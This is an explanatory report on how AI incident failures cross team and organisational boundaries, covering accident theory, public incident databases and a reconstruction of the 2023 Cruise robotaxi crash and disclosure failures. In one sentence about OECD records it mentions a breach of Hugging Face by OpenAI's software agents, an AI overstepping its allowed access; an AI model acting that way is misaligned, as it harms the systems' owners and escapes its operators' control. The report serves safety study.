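# How failures pass between teams and organisations in AI incidents, and how to assign safety responsibilities

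## What it means for a failure to cross an organisational boundary

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Incidents often involve several groups, which may work for different companies: one collects the data, another trains the model, another tests it, and another decides whether to release it. Sociologists and engineers have studied how failures pass between such groups since the 1970s, using disasters such as the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the loss of two American space shuttles. Most of the concepts they developed also apply to AI incidents.

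In an invented case, a software company sells hospitals a model that sorts patients' messages into "urgent" and "routine", and pays a contractor to label the training messages. In March the contractor's staff keep disagreeing about messages that mention a tight chest but no pain, so the contractor rewrites its labelling guide to count them as routine. In April the company's model team retrains the model on the new labels. The model then passes the test team's check on a thousand messages kept back from training, which the same contractor labelled under the same guide. In May a nurse writes to the company's support desk that worrying messages are turning up in the routine queue. A support agent files the report as a request for a new setting, and two weeks later a patient having a heart attack waits nine hours for a reply.

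The failures in this story belong to different layers, or kinds of work. The labelling guide is part of the data layer, which covers collection, labelling and logs. The retrained model is part of the technical layer, which covers models, code and infrastructure. The test and the complaint are part of the oversight layer, which covers testing, monitoring, approval and regulation. An organisational boundary is a line between teams or organisations with different managers, goals or information. A boundary can fall within a layer, as it does between the test team and the support desk, which both do oversight work. Work can also span layers without crossing a boundary, as when one engineer changes both data and code. A handoff passes work, information or responsibility across a boundary. The delivery of the new labels and the nurse's letter were both handoffs.

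A cascade is a chain in which one failure causes, enables or hides the next, in another layer or across a boundary. Here the new guide caused the model's error, the test labels hid it, and the misfiled letter allowed it to continue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the narrower term "cross-layer cascade" for a failure that starts at one stage of an AI system's work and spreads through the system's own connections, as when a poisoned document leads to a harmful action. The paper's eight stages run from source data to action and feedback but don't include testing or approval, so a test that wrongly reassures people would be hard to place.

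A contributing factor is any condition without which an incident would have been less likely or less harmful. The invented case has at least four. A condition can be a contributing factor even if nobody behaved badly. The contractor, for example, had a sensible reason to want its labellers to agree.

### Four ways a handoff fails

Sometimes one side knows something the other needs to know, and the information does not reach them. On the Piper Alpha oil platform in July 1988, operators finished the evening shift handover unaware that a relief valve was missing from one of the pump systems. Tombs gives this account in *Piper Alpha* (1990), which draws on the technical investigation and was written before the public inquiry had reported.

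Sometimes the message arrives but the two sides assume it means different things. Colleagues had told the software engineers for NASA's Mars Polar Lander that a certain signal from the landing legs meant touchdown. The legs also produced false signals as they unfolded during the descent, so the software shut the engines down early and the craft crashed. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the legs and the software both performed correctly.

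A task may also have no owner. After Ontario closed a government laboratory that tested drinking water, private companies did the testing, but no rule required them to report bacterial contamination to the relevant ministries. In the Walkerton outbreak, which Dulac and colleagues also analyse, 2,400 people fell ill and seven died.

Finally, the person who receives a warning may lack the decision right needed to act on it. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, such as stopping a test or approving a release. NASA's internal safety organisation depended on the agency's management for authority and money. Vaughan writes in *System Effects* that it could not run independent tests to challenge the engineers' view of the shuttle's known defects. The usual remedy is escalation, which means passing a warning to someone with more authority or wider knowledge. Escalation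 across a boundary adds another handoff, which can also fail.

One way to tell these failures apart is to ask what would have repaired the handoff.

| Failure | In the invented case | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Information is lost | The model team never hears that the guide has changed | A notice that reaches the model team |
| Assumptions differ | Testers take the labels for medical judgements; the contractor wanted consistency | An agreed statement of what a label means |
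| Nobody owns the task | No one has the job of reviewing changes to the guide for medical risk | A named reviewer |
| The person warned cannot act | The support agent has no power to withdraw the model | Authority to pause it, or a direct line to someone who has that authority |

This is a working classification for reading incident records, and one incident can fall under several headings. Earlier lists concentrate on information. The sociologist Barry Turner, as Tombs summarises him, sorted the information that could have prevented a disaster into four kinds: information that nobody knew, that people knew but did not fully appreciate, that someone knew but nobody combined with other knowledge in time, and that had no place in the prevailing way of thinking. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) describes three types of "information impairment". Neither scheme obviously covers cases where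 everyone knows enough but the authority or the duty to act is missing. Tombs comes closest, by arguing that managers on North Sea platforms discounted warnings because they came from workers and trade unions. The obstacle there was power, since the people who knew about the dangers had no standing with those who could use that knowledge.

### How theorists explain accidents in organisations

Turner's own explanation starts from warnings scattered among groups. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) compared public inquiries into three disasters and found common features, including rigid institutional beliefs, "decoy" problems that drew attention away from larger ones, and neglected complaints from outsiders. Each disaster followed what he called an incubation period, when events that conflicted with accepted beliefs about the hazard built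 up unnoticed. He called the uneven spread of knowledge "variable disjunction of information". In a passage reproduced in Management-Issues' *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, he expected it to occur where a problem has vague goals and people have no routine for solving it. In the invented case, the hospital saw the symptom and the contractor knew the cause, but nobody knew both.

Turner also gave a reason why investigators can hope to trace such failures. An organisation carries out a mistaken instruction in the same orderly way as a sound one, through the same staff and channels, so the consequences of an unintended event "trace out a portion of the structure" that was already there. *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) quotes this phrase from his later work.

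The American sociologist Charles Perrow, who began his theory after Three Mile Island in 1979, focused less on who knew what and more on how the parts of a system connect. He identified two properties that matter. Interactive complexity is the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly alters the others, with little slack for anyone to intervene. In a system with both, small failures combine unexpectedly and their effects spread before operators can work out what is happening. Perrow called this a system accident and thought it inevitable in such systems, but he did not think most accidents were of this kind. In the passages Bills and colleagues reproduce, he attributes most accidents in risky systems to one major, preventable failure and only "a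 substantial minority" to unexpected interactions. If the invented company retrained its model automatically every night, it would be tightly coupled to the contractor. A fortnight's wait between new labels and a new model would loosen that coupling.

The best-known image in the field is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes a hazardous system as having a series of defences, some engineered, like alarms, and others dependent on people or procedures. Each defence has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, except that these holes keep opening, closing and moving. One hole seldom does harm, and an accident usually happens only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. Active failures, the unsafe acts of people in direct contact with the system, tend to open holes briefly. Latent conditions are the long-lasting results of decisions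 by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and those decisions need not have been mistakes. These conditions can lie dormant for years, so people can look for them before anything goes wrong.

The slices in the picture are separate, but Diane Vaughan's study of NASA explains why real slices may not be. NASA lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 after years of erosion in the O-rings, seals in its booster rockets. It lost Columbia in 2003 after years of foam breaking loose during launch. Everyone at the agency knew of both problems. Before every launch, a four-tier Flight Readiness Review, open and deliberately adversarial, examined the engineers' risk assessments. But the reviewers depended on the project groups for their data and analysis. Once a project group had judged the damage safe to fly with, its conclusion went up the hierarchy as the basis for the next assessment, and the review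 ratified it. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure and its overseers' dependence on other people's information obscure how serious a problem is. This can happen without concealment, and Vaughan writes that her earlier research on Challenger led her to conclude that the accident came from mistake and not misconduct. The invented test team was in the same position as the reviewers, because its evidence came from the contractor whose labels needed checking.

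The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen treated safety as a problem of control. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes a hierarchy running from legislators through regulators, company managers and work planners to the people who operate a hazardous process. Each level sends rules and plans down and needs accurate reports from below, and "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". People at every level also adjust their work to save effort and money, and these adjustments move the whole system towards the limit of safe operation. When a system has several defences, a breach of one has no visible effect and may go unnoticed. In Rasmussen's example, the Zeebrugge ferry accident, people in different places and at different times made decisions about added equipment, lorry loads, passenger numbers, berths, the timetable and the docking procedure.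 Each was trying to keep local costs down, and none could see how far the others had already reduced the safety margin.

Nancy Leveson of MIT turned a similar view into a formal model called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Modeling and Processes). Dulac and colleagues describe it as having three elements. A constraint is a limit on behaviour that keeps the system safe, such as the requirement that the lander's descent engines stay on until it reaches the ground. A control structure is the hierarchy of people, rules and machines that enforces the constraints. A process model is the picture of the system that each controller, human or automated, works from. An accident happens when the control structure fails to enforce a constraint. One common reason is that part of the system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. In the invented labelling guide example, the testers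 still assumed the old labels after the labels changed in March.

These five accounts were not developed independently, so their differences are more informative than their agreement. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) describes how Reason developed his model over about ten years, amid debates in which the ideas of Turner, Perrow and Rasmussen were circulating.

### Whether a chain is the right picture

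Reason's diagram shows an arrow passing through a row of holes. Dulac and colleagues reject the idea behind such drawings, that an accident is a chain of failures each leading directly to the next. They attribute this idea to Perrow and to nearly all other safety research. If accidents were chains, they argue, preventing them would mean making each link more reliable, adding backups, or putting barriers between the links, and a barrier is only another link that can fail. These measures don't help when every component works as specified, as on the Mars Polar Lander. Rasmussen objects instead to the idea that independent errors merely coincided. He reads the court reports on Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl as evidence of drift under competitive pressure. If someone had prevented the act that set off the accident, another act would very likely have set it off later.

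Both objections count strongly against the idea of an accident as a single line of unrelated failures. They apply less to Reason's text than to his picture, because a latent condition can weaken several defences at once. Turner also thought that most accidents had at least six or seven starting points.

In the invented case, the guide led separately to the faulty model and the faulty test, so a diagram of the failure should branch at the guide instead of running in a straight line from guide to model to test to complaint. It should also show that the hospital had no way to send feedback to whoever could correct the labels, which a list of events would leave out. A cascade is better understood as one route through a branching map that includes missing feedback. Some methods of reconstructing accidents, such as Rasmussen's AcciMap, draw maps of this kind.

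The theorists also disagree about whether more checks make a system safer. Reason recommends more effective defences. Perrow, in *Normal Accidents*, argues that added warnings and safeguards make a system more complex and can create new kinds of accident. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac and colleagues accept the example but think Perrow was too pessimistic, because redundancy is only one way to make a system safer and many of the others make it simpler. They point to air traffic control, which divides the sky into sectors, strictly limits what happens when one controller hands an aircraft to the next, and keeps enough distance between aircraft for controllers to correct a mistake. The dispute matters to AI developers because a new approval step run by a separate team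 adds both a safeguard and a handoff.

### Three claims about handoffs

Someone who says that serious AI incidents "happen at the handoffs" could mean any of three things.

- PRESENCE: most serious incidents contain a failed handoff among their contributing factors.
- CONCENTRATION: handoffs fail more often, per opportunity, than work inside one team. In symbols, f_h / n_h > f_t / n_t, where n_h is the number of handoffs and f_h the number that fail, and n_t and f_t are the same counts for comparable steps within teams.
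- LEVERAGE: improving handoffs prevents more harm than equal effort spent elsewhere.

PRESENCE and LEVERAGE can be true even when CONCENTRATION is false. Suppose a lab has had 20 serious incidents, and 16 of them (80%) include a failed handoff, so PRESENCE is true. Over the same period, its staff made 10,000 handoffs, of which 100 failed, and completed 5,000 comparable steps inside single teams, of which 100 also failed. Handoffs failed 1% of the time and steps inside teams failed 2% of the time, so CONCENTRATION is false for this lab. LEVERAGE could still be true. If the two kinds of failure do similar harm, and the lab could halve handoff failures by spending a week on a shared form but would need a year of retraining to halve the others, the form is the better use of its effort.

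PRESENCE depends on where an investigator draws the boundaries. Two shifts on an oil platform count as separate teams if having different information is enough to make them so, and dividing an organisation more finely turns more of its work into handoffs. CONCENTRATION requires a count of the handoffs that went well. Perrow noted, in a passage Bills and colleagues quote, that accident investigations examine only systems that failed and leave out those with the same characteristics that did not. LEVERAGE requires evidence about remedies, including what they cost and whether the harm fell after someone adopted them.

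## Choosing the records: what incident databases, postmortems and inquiries can show

Turner built his theory of disasters from public inquiries, and Rasmussen worked from court reports. These documents can show who sent a warning, who received it and what authority that person had. Few AI incidents have comparable records. For most, the public record is a handful of news stories, which volunteers, researchers or software gather into a database. Some companies also publish a postmortem, a written account of what happened, why, and what will change. Outsiders have investigated a few incidents. Tracing a failure from one team to the next requires knowing which of these records exist and what information their writers had access to.

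### Four public collections

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database in 2018, modelling it on aviation's accident records. The Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document through a web form. An editor checks the submission and attaches it to an "incident ID", the database's short account of an event. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new IDs between May and July 2026, which took the numbering to 1618.

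A few people do most of this work. The AI Incident Database credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with submitting 902 new incidents, and what he looks into affects what the database contains. For example, the summer 2026 batch has a large cluster from Kosovo because he noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched back through the local press. He warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

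The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions for deciding what counts as an incident. Was there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did that system help cause the harm? Was there harm, or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate? To judge causation, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

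The database's "incidents" therefore include only some near misses. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors also normally leave out errors that never get beyond testing. This matters because assessing the CONCENTRATION claim requires a count of the handoffs that went well, and the database will seldom have an entry for a tester's warning that reached the release team in time.

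Each entry has a title, a date, a description of about 500 characters and four main fields: the developer, the deployer (whoever operated or chose the system), the harmed party and the systems involved.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and later became an open public-interest resource, according to OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) describes an editorial team that finds cases, processes media reports submitted by the public and publishes the results in an online spreadsheet, which had more than 1,100 entries in July 2023. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository's definition covers only sudden events that become public and cause or could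 cause harm. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak) compares the fields of the collections that existed in 2022. It lists AIAAIC fields including the system's country, sector, operator and purpose, but no separate field for its developer, so a reader cannot easily tell the company that made a system from the organisation that used it.

The OECD uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. Language models then label each event as an incident, a hazard or neither, and summarise it from three of the articles. An incident must lead, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard could plausibly lead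 to such harm. Each record includes fields for the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and how much autonomy the system had.

By mid-September 2026, OECD's *AIM* (2025) listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. That is more than ten times the AI Incident Database's total, but the two numbers measure different things. *AIM*'s hazards include a speech in which a bank's chief executive warned about job losses from AI.

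A bigger problem for tracing handoffs is that the monitor's software adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD says that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event, and a careful postmortem or an official finding will rarely be ready by then. The software also groups some articles wrongly. An OECD entry dated 4 September 2026 combines two unrelated events: a breach by OpenAI's software agents of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a copyright lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft.

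The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all of its 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, so a case that appears in both has not been confirmed twice. MIT has a company called Arcola AI classify the incidents with language models, and publishes a severity rating for each of ten kinds of harm, along with the confidence of each classification.

The severity ratings are also rough. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports that when two expert reviewers independently classified ten incidents, their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random ratings would produce. The researchers think incomplete incident reports probably contributed to the disagreement. After the researchers improved the instructions for Anthropic's model Opus 4.6, it agreed with the reviewers' final labels at least as well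 as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This test favours the model because the instructions were tuned on the same ten incidents. Still, the reviewers' low agreement suggests that replacing the software with people would not make the ratings much more reliable.

MIT also classifies only 2% of the incidents as arising before deployment. That figure is not evidence that few things go wrong inside labs, given the editors' rule about errors caught in testing.

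### What the taxonomies record

Researchers have added further labels to some entries in the AI Incident Database, including those of the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy, which covers technical causes. An annotator records what the system was for (such as face recognition), how it worked (such as a particular type of neural network) and the technical fault behind the harm. The annotator marks each label "known" or "potential", keeps the passage that supports it and explains the choice. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) points out that this scheme does not fit cases in which the technology worked as intended, such as a deepfake made to deceive.

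The harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) focuses on consequences. It separates tangible harm, which involves observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. It also separates harm that happened from near misses and from risks that have not yet led to an event. In the version that the AI Incident Database publishes, annotators also record whether anyone had deployed or sold the system, and whether the event was a test by a developer or researcher under controlled conditions.

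Only some incidents in the database have taxonomy labels. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the database had more than 750 incidents, of which 188 had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels. Sidhu and colleagues found in 2026 that no taxonomy had been applied to the whole database.

Even a database with complete coverage would not show the handoffs between teams and organisations. In the invented hospital case, a contractor changed its labelling guide and a model began to sort heart attack symptoms as routine. A GMF annotator would record the goal as sorting messages, the method as a text classifier and the failure as bad training labels. The annotator would probably mark that failure as "potential", since a news story is unlikely to quote the labelling guide. A CSET annotator would record tangible harm to a patient's health from a deployed system and, in the main fields, name the software company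 as developer, the hospital as deployer and the patient as the harmed party.

Even if all of this were correct, a reader would not know that the model team never heard about the new guide, or that the support agent filed the nurse's letter as a request for a new setting. Neither taxonomy covers which team knew something or who made a decision.

In 2022, Turri and Dzombak similarly found that existing schemes relied too heavily on observable features and recorded too little about underlying causes. They also wanted longer timelines that log changes to the data and each retraining of the model. In the hospital case, such a timeline would show the March change to the guide next to the April retraining, which is most of the technical explanation. To explain the rest, it would also need a column recording who had been told.

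### What companies disclosed after incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka asked what people can learn from the AI Incident Database if they don't expect it to explain technical failures. They downloaded the database in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified every incident by who had built the system, who had deployed it and whom it had harmed. They then studied the 48 incidents that editors had tagged as having a response, reading 638 reports. Finally, they grouped similar incidents to see which kinds drew a response.

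The developer and deployer were both known in 71.5% of the database's incidents, and in almost 45% of all incidents they were the same organisation. That leaves roughly a quarter of incidents where they differed, and so where the record shows at least one boundary between organisations. Where they were the same, any failed handoff between the builders and the operators happened inside one organisation, and the developer and deployer fields cannot show it.

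The tag for responses was meant for public, official statements by the system's alleged developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 tagged reports fitted that description (one passage of the paper gives the total as 64). One of the five was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages within a day of its release. The official responses promised improvement but didn't explain what each company had learned or would do differently.

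Many of the other tagged reports included companies' answers to questions from journalists or regulators. The companies often blamed somebody else. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, its publisher said that an outside supplier had assured it that humans wrote them. When an algorithm for predicting sepsis performed worse in a hospital than advertised, its developer said that customers could adapt it to their own practice. These remarks give only one side's account, but they are useful leads for tracing handoffs because each identifies a boundary and a disputed assumption about what the other side had done.

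The paper's other patterns need more caution. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of those with responses. Most of this second group were deepfakes, and the tagged "responses" came from victims, campaigners and legislators. The comparison therefore mixes public reaction with corporate accountability, and doesn't show that companies respond less often when they are identified.

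Some evidence also suggested that organisations get better answers than individual users. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay but opened a formal probe within a month when an incident harmed another organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and 48 incidents are too few to support a firmer conclusion.

They accept the criticism that news reports generally lack the detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a mistake. The exception they give is Carl Macrae's analysis, which identified 24 sources of risk, including organisational and cultural ones, behind the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Transport regulators had investigated that crash and published their reports, whereas most incidents in the database have no such reports.

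### Where the database editors are unsure

The editors, Paeth and colleagues, explain that some incidents have no clear beginning or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty components entered the process, and the harm to families continued long after the accusations. Anyone tracing a cascade through such a case has to choose a starting date, and that choice can change which team appears to be the origin.

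Repeated failures are hard to count. If a translation system makes the same offensive mistake for thousands of people, an editor can record one incident or thousands. The database has a "variant" category for separate events that involve the same system and similar causes and harms, but editors still have to decide when to use it.

Harm can also be spread across so many people that no single victim stands out, as when YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election fraud content to people who already doubted the result. Often the facts are missing, either because outsiders can't get them or because the logs were inadequate or someone destroyed them. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps.

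McGregor (2026) argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that one reason companies write so little down is the risk of being sued. A person who sues for damages has to establish harm, and a court can require the company to hand over its documents. A frank internal account of what went wrong would help the claimant, so the organisations that understand a failure best also risk the most by describing it. Many instead collect complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws without calling any of them incidents.

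McGregor proposes bringing legal and engineering departments together. Companies would gather incident information internally, and their lawyers would help turn it into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could close a gap inside a company, but it would also create a new handoff, in which an engineer might receive a requirement without learning about the incident behind it. Outsiders would gain little, because a process designed to limit liability is unlikely to leave a full record of who failed to act on what they were told. If they find no internal account of a failed handoff, that is only weak evidence that none occurred.

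### Four kinds of record compared

To trace a handoff, investigators need both what Sidhu and colleagues call technical context, such as logs of what users and software agents did, and organisational context, such as design changes after release and the routes for approval and escalation. Logs alone would miss many warnings. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Those reports end up in support tickets and in the memories of the staff who handled them.

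The table compares the information that different authors can usually get. Here, a commissioned investigation is one that outside experts or lawyers carry out at the request of the organisation involved. An official inquiry is one run by a public authority, such as a transport safety board or a regulator. The last two rows describe common arrangements, but contracts and laws differ, so each case needs checking.

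| Record | Access to logs | Access to staff | Power to compel | Control over scope and redaction | Questions about handoffs it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | Only what its sources published | None, beyond quotations in its sources | None | Editors write the summary but cannot restore what their sources left out | Which organisations took part? Who suffered harm? Does a fuller record exist? |
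| Company postmortem | Its own logs, and whatever partners share | Its own staff | Managers can instruct employees, but not other companies | The company controls both | What passed between its own teams, if it chooses to say? What did it receive from partners? |
| Commissioned investigation | Whatever the client agrees to provide | Staff the client makes available, and others who volunteer | Usually none in law | The client usually sets the scope and often decides what to publish | Do the teams' accounts agree? Did the person who received the warning have the authority to act? |
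| Official inquiry | Often the logs of several organisations | Often witnesses from each side | Often, within limits set by law | The authority sets the scope; law may require redactions | What did each side know, and when? Who had the duty to act? Did the regulator miss anything? |

In the hospital case, a database entry would point a reader to the software company and the hospital. The company's postmortem might explain the faulty labels but leave out the nurse's letter, which is more embarrassing. An outside expert hired by the company could find the letter if the terms of the work covered the support desk. Only someone with access to all three organisations could compare what the contractor thought it had announced, what the model team received and what the hospital believed it was buying.

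Outside investigators can also depend on the organisation under investigation for their data, as NASA's flight reviewers depended on the project groups. If a company selects the logs, even an honest, independent expert may be working from a misleading sample. Legal powers reduce this danger but don't remove it. According to an OECD entry from September 2026, federal investigations revealed that Tesla had withheld key data on two fatal crashes in which its driving software was active. Someone reading only Tesla's own statements would have had little chance of discovering this.

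Most AI incidents have no record this complete. In 2024, Dixon and Frase proposed that the United States create an independent agency, modelled on the boards that examine transport accidents, to investigate significant AI incidents.

### A procedure for choosing records

The databases are best for finding cases and counting recorded harms, and the fuller records are best for tracing handoffs. The work can therefore start with the databases and then move to the fuller records.

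1. Search more than one database, by company as well as by type of system, and note the date. Editors merge and revise entries, so the same search may give a different total a month later.
2. Open the reports attached to each entry and remove duplicates. Do not add the MIT tracker's cases to those of the AI Incident Database, because they are the same cases.
3. Count the incidents and the kinds of harm, and state whether near misses or hazards are included. Do not turn the totals into accident rates, since the databases do not record how many systems were in use without trouble.
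4. For each case worth tracing, look for a fuller record. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to prefer regulators' notices, court filings, official investigations and company disclosures when these are public and readable, so an entry's own links are a good place to start.
5. Keep a list of the cases for which no fuller record turned up. Cases that drew an investigation are likely to be deadlier or more heavily regulated than the rest, and a reader needs to know how many were left behind.
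6. For each suspected handoff, find an account from both sides. If only one side has published, treat its description of the other as a claim.
7. Beside each source, write down what its author had reason to leave out.

The last step, which takes a few minutes, is to consider what each document's author had reason to omit. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution can be an authority on what it did and still protect itself when it describes who was responsible. A company facing a lawsuit has reason to omit that its staff had warned their managers. A supplier has reason to stress how freely customers could change the product, and a regulator may prefer not to discuss a complaint that it received and closed. Journalists may leave out a detail such as a change to a labelling guide simply because readers would find it dull. If a document does not mention something its author had reason to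 omit, the right entry in the notes is "unknown".

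## Reconstructing an incident step by step

Once investigators have the records, they can follow seven steps to reconstruct the incident as a sequence of events and examine each handoff.

1. Build a dated timeline. Give every event a time and a source, and where sources conflict, keep both versions.
2. Draw who controlled whom and who informed whom. Include contractors, owners and regulators.
3. Beside each event, write who knew what at that moment and who had the authority to act on it.
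4. Mark every point where the chain crossed an organisational boundary.
5. Classify each failure as lost information, differing assumptions, a task without an owner, a person unable to act, or "not a handoff failure".
6. Ask whether the harm would still have followed if this handoff had worked and nothing else had changed. Specify which harm.
7. State a level of confidence. Below, "high" means that recorded data, documents from the time or accounts from both sides support the finding. "Medium" means that it rests mainly on one side's account, and "low" that it is an inference.

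The collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 suits this procedure because its record is unusually full. Cruise, which General Motors mostly owned, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to explain what the car did. Cruise (2024) then filed the law firm's report with a state regulator, with a redacted version of Exponent's analysis attached. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, and their assignment did not cover the safety of Cruise's cars. The record therefore covers what Cruise's staff wrote to each other better than what officials saw and heard.

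### The collision

At about 9:29 p.m. a pedestrian crossed against the signal and stopped in the path of a human-driven Nissan. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of the Cruise car, which had nobody inside. The Cruise car sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact and hit her at 18.6 mph.

The car's software then had to choose a response. It would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person, but pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It located the impact using its record of where nearby objects had been just beforehand. But the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's lidar (its laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg. The software placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over.

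The car stopped 1.78 seconds after first touching her and set off again 0.05 seconds later. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map labelled the edge of the lane wrongly, so the software kept looking for a place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. As with the Mars Polar Lander, the parts worked as their designers had specified.

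An organisational boundary separated Cruise from its remote assistants, who were contractors in Arizona and could see and hear what the car recorded. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the timelines in the two reports and found that the assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. By then it was already moving, and it came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. The car had paused for only a twentieth of a second, so even a perfect warning to the assistants would have come too late to keep it still. The fix would have been to give a person the right to decide when the car moved again, and to keep it still until they approved. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests this, along with keeping a safety driver in the car while the technology was still developing.

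### What Cruise's staff learned overnight

The car caused all of the pedestrian's injuries that it was responsible for within nine seconds. What Cruise's staff did afterwards affected what the public and regulators knew, how long similar cars stayed on the road, and what happened to the company. The timeline from Quinn Emanuel's report shows how the news spread that night.

- **By 9:45 p.m.** Field contractors reach the scene. One of them takes more than 100 photos and videos and sees a trail of blood two to three car lengths long. Cruise tells him to bring his phone to its premises instead of posting the images in the usual channel. He believes this was to protect the woman's privacy.
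- **12:16 a.m.** Press staff, who do not know about the dragging, draft a line for journalists: the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting her.
- **2:14 a.m.** The full 45-second video, which shows the dragging, becomes available. Nobody receives a notice, because the system sends one only after it has processed all the car's data.
- **2:23 a.m.** The contractor's images are in Cruise's incident database.
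- **3:45 a.m.** The director of systems integrity works out from the remote assistance data that the car moved with the woman beneath it. He posts this in an online "war room" with 77 people in it.
- **6:00 a.m.** More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging. At 6:25 the chief operating officer messages six other senior leaders about it.
- **6:45 a.m.** Senior leaders discuss whether to correct what Cruise has told the press and decide not to.

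Some information was lost during the night, and no record shows anyone from Cruise asking the remote assistants what they had seen until 10 October. But the leaders knew the main fact by 6:45 a.m., before any meeting with a regulator, and the press team went on giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon. The line was an honest mistake at 12:16 a.m., but its use after the leaders' meeting was the result of a choice. Better communication between the contractors and the crisis team would probably not have stopped Cruise from misleading people after that meeting.

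At 12:40 p.m. that day, the engineering and safety teams asked whether to take the whole fleet off the road until they had a fix. This handoff worked too, because the warning reached the chief executive and the chief operating officer, who had the authority to act. They judged the data insufficient to justify a shutdown, which may have been a bad decision.

### What regulators were told

Three regulators depended heavily on Cruise for evidence about the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal vehicle safety agency, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued the permit to run cars without drivers, and the state's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise to charge for rides.

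Cruise planned to play the full video at its briefings on 3 October and wait for questions. Before the NHTSA meeting, notes of a preparatory call recorded the movement after the impact as the "biggest issue candidly". In the meeting, at 10:30 a.m., the video kept freezing. The presenter paused it after the impact and never restarted it, and nobody mentioned the dragging. An hour later, the same presenter had connection trouble again in the DMV meeting. The chief legal officer attended that meeting and told the lawyers that he had entered and left it without knowing about the dragging.

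At a fourth meeting, at 3:30 p.m., the same presenter showed the same video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. Again nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, but this time the connection held. The officials noticed that the car had moved, asked to see the video again and questioned Cruise about it. The DMV might have noticed too if its connection had worked. Telling the officials about the dragging would have been safer, but nobody had the job of making sure that happened. Quinn Emanuel concluded that no single person or team had taken responsibility for full disclosure.

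The timeline needs checking even in a report this detailed. The report lists a briefing for the mayor's office at 9:05 a.m. in one place and 10:05 in another. The later time is more likely, because the presenter was also on the preparatory call for NHTSA, which began at 9:05. Other conflicts are harder to resolve. Most of the Cruise staff at the DMV meeting said that the DMV saw the full video, but the DMV stated in its order that the footage ended at the first stop, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer was inconclusive.

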